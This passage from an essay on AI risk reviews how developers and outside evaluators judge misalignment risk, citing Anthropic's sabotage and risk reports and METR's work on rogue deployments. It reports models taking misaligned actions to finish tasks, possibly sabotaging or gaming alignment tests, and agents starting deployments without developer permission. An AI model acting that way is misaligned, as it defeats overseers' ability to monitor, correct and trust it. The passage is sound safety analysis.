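Execution failure still gives some protection when the person using the model can't judge its work. A novice who follows faulty instructions for a dangerous experiment may not know which step was wrong, while an expert could correct it. Premise 3 does not cover misuse, but a catastrophe that a person causes with a model's help would be just as serious as one the model causes itself. Sohl-Dickstein listed terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction among risks at least as plausible as an accidentally misaligned superintelligence.

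### Coherence in risk assessments

Developers now make claims about coherence when they assess their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models in summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage. These are separate protections, because a model could have either a dangerous goal or the skill to pursue it without having the other.

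Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, bases its argument partly on the absence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals. It also cites the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as a reason to think the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment. In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals either, but that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. The incidents Anthropic disclosed later in the year also fit that description.

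Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes between pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some, as when a model has a harmful aim only in high-stakes situations. Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely and expects little harm from the context-dependent kind, but acknowledges that the latter may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

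Part of the report's reasoning is that a model inclined to do harm would probably try more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. This is a good argument about reversible harm, but it is weaker when the harm can't be reversed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents.

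Outside evaluators have put more weight on what models cannot do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. The main finding, as summarised in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), was that the agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust.

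In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's review of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

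If limited capability is the main protection, it will weaken as models complete longer and harder tasks. A lack of lasting dangerous aims could protect people for longer, but it is harder to establish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.
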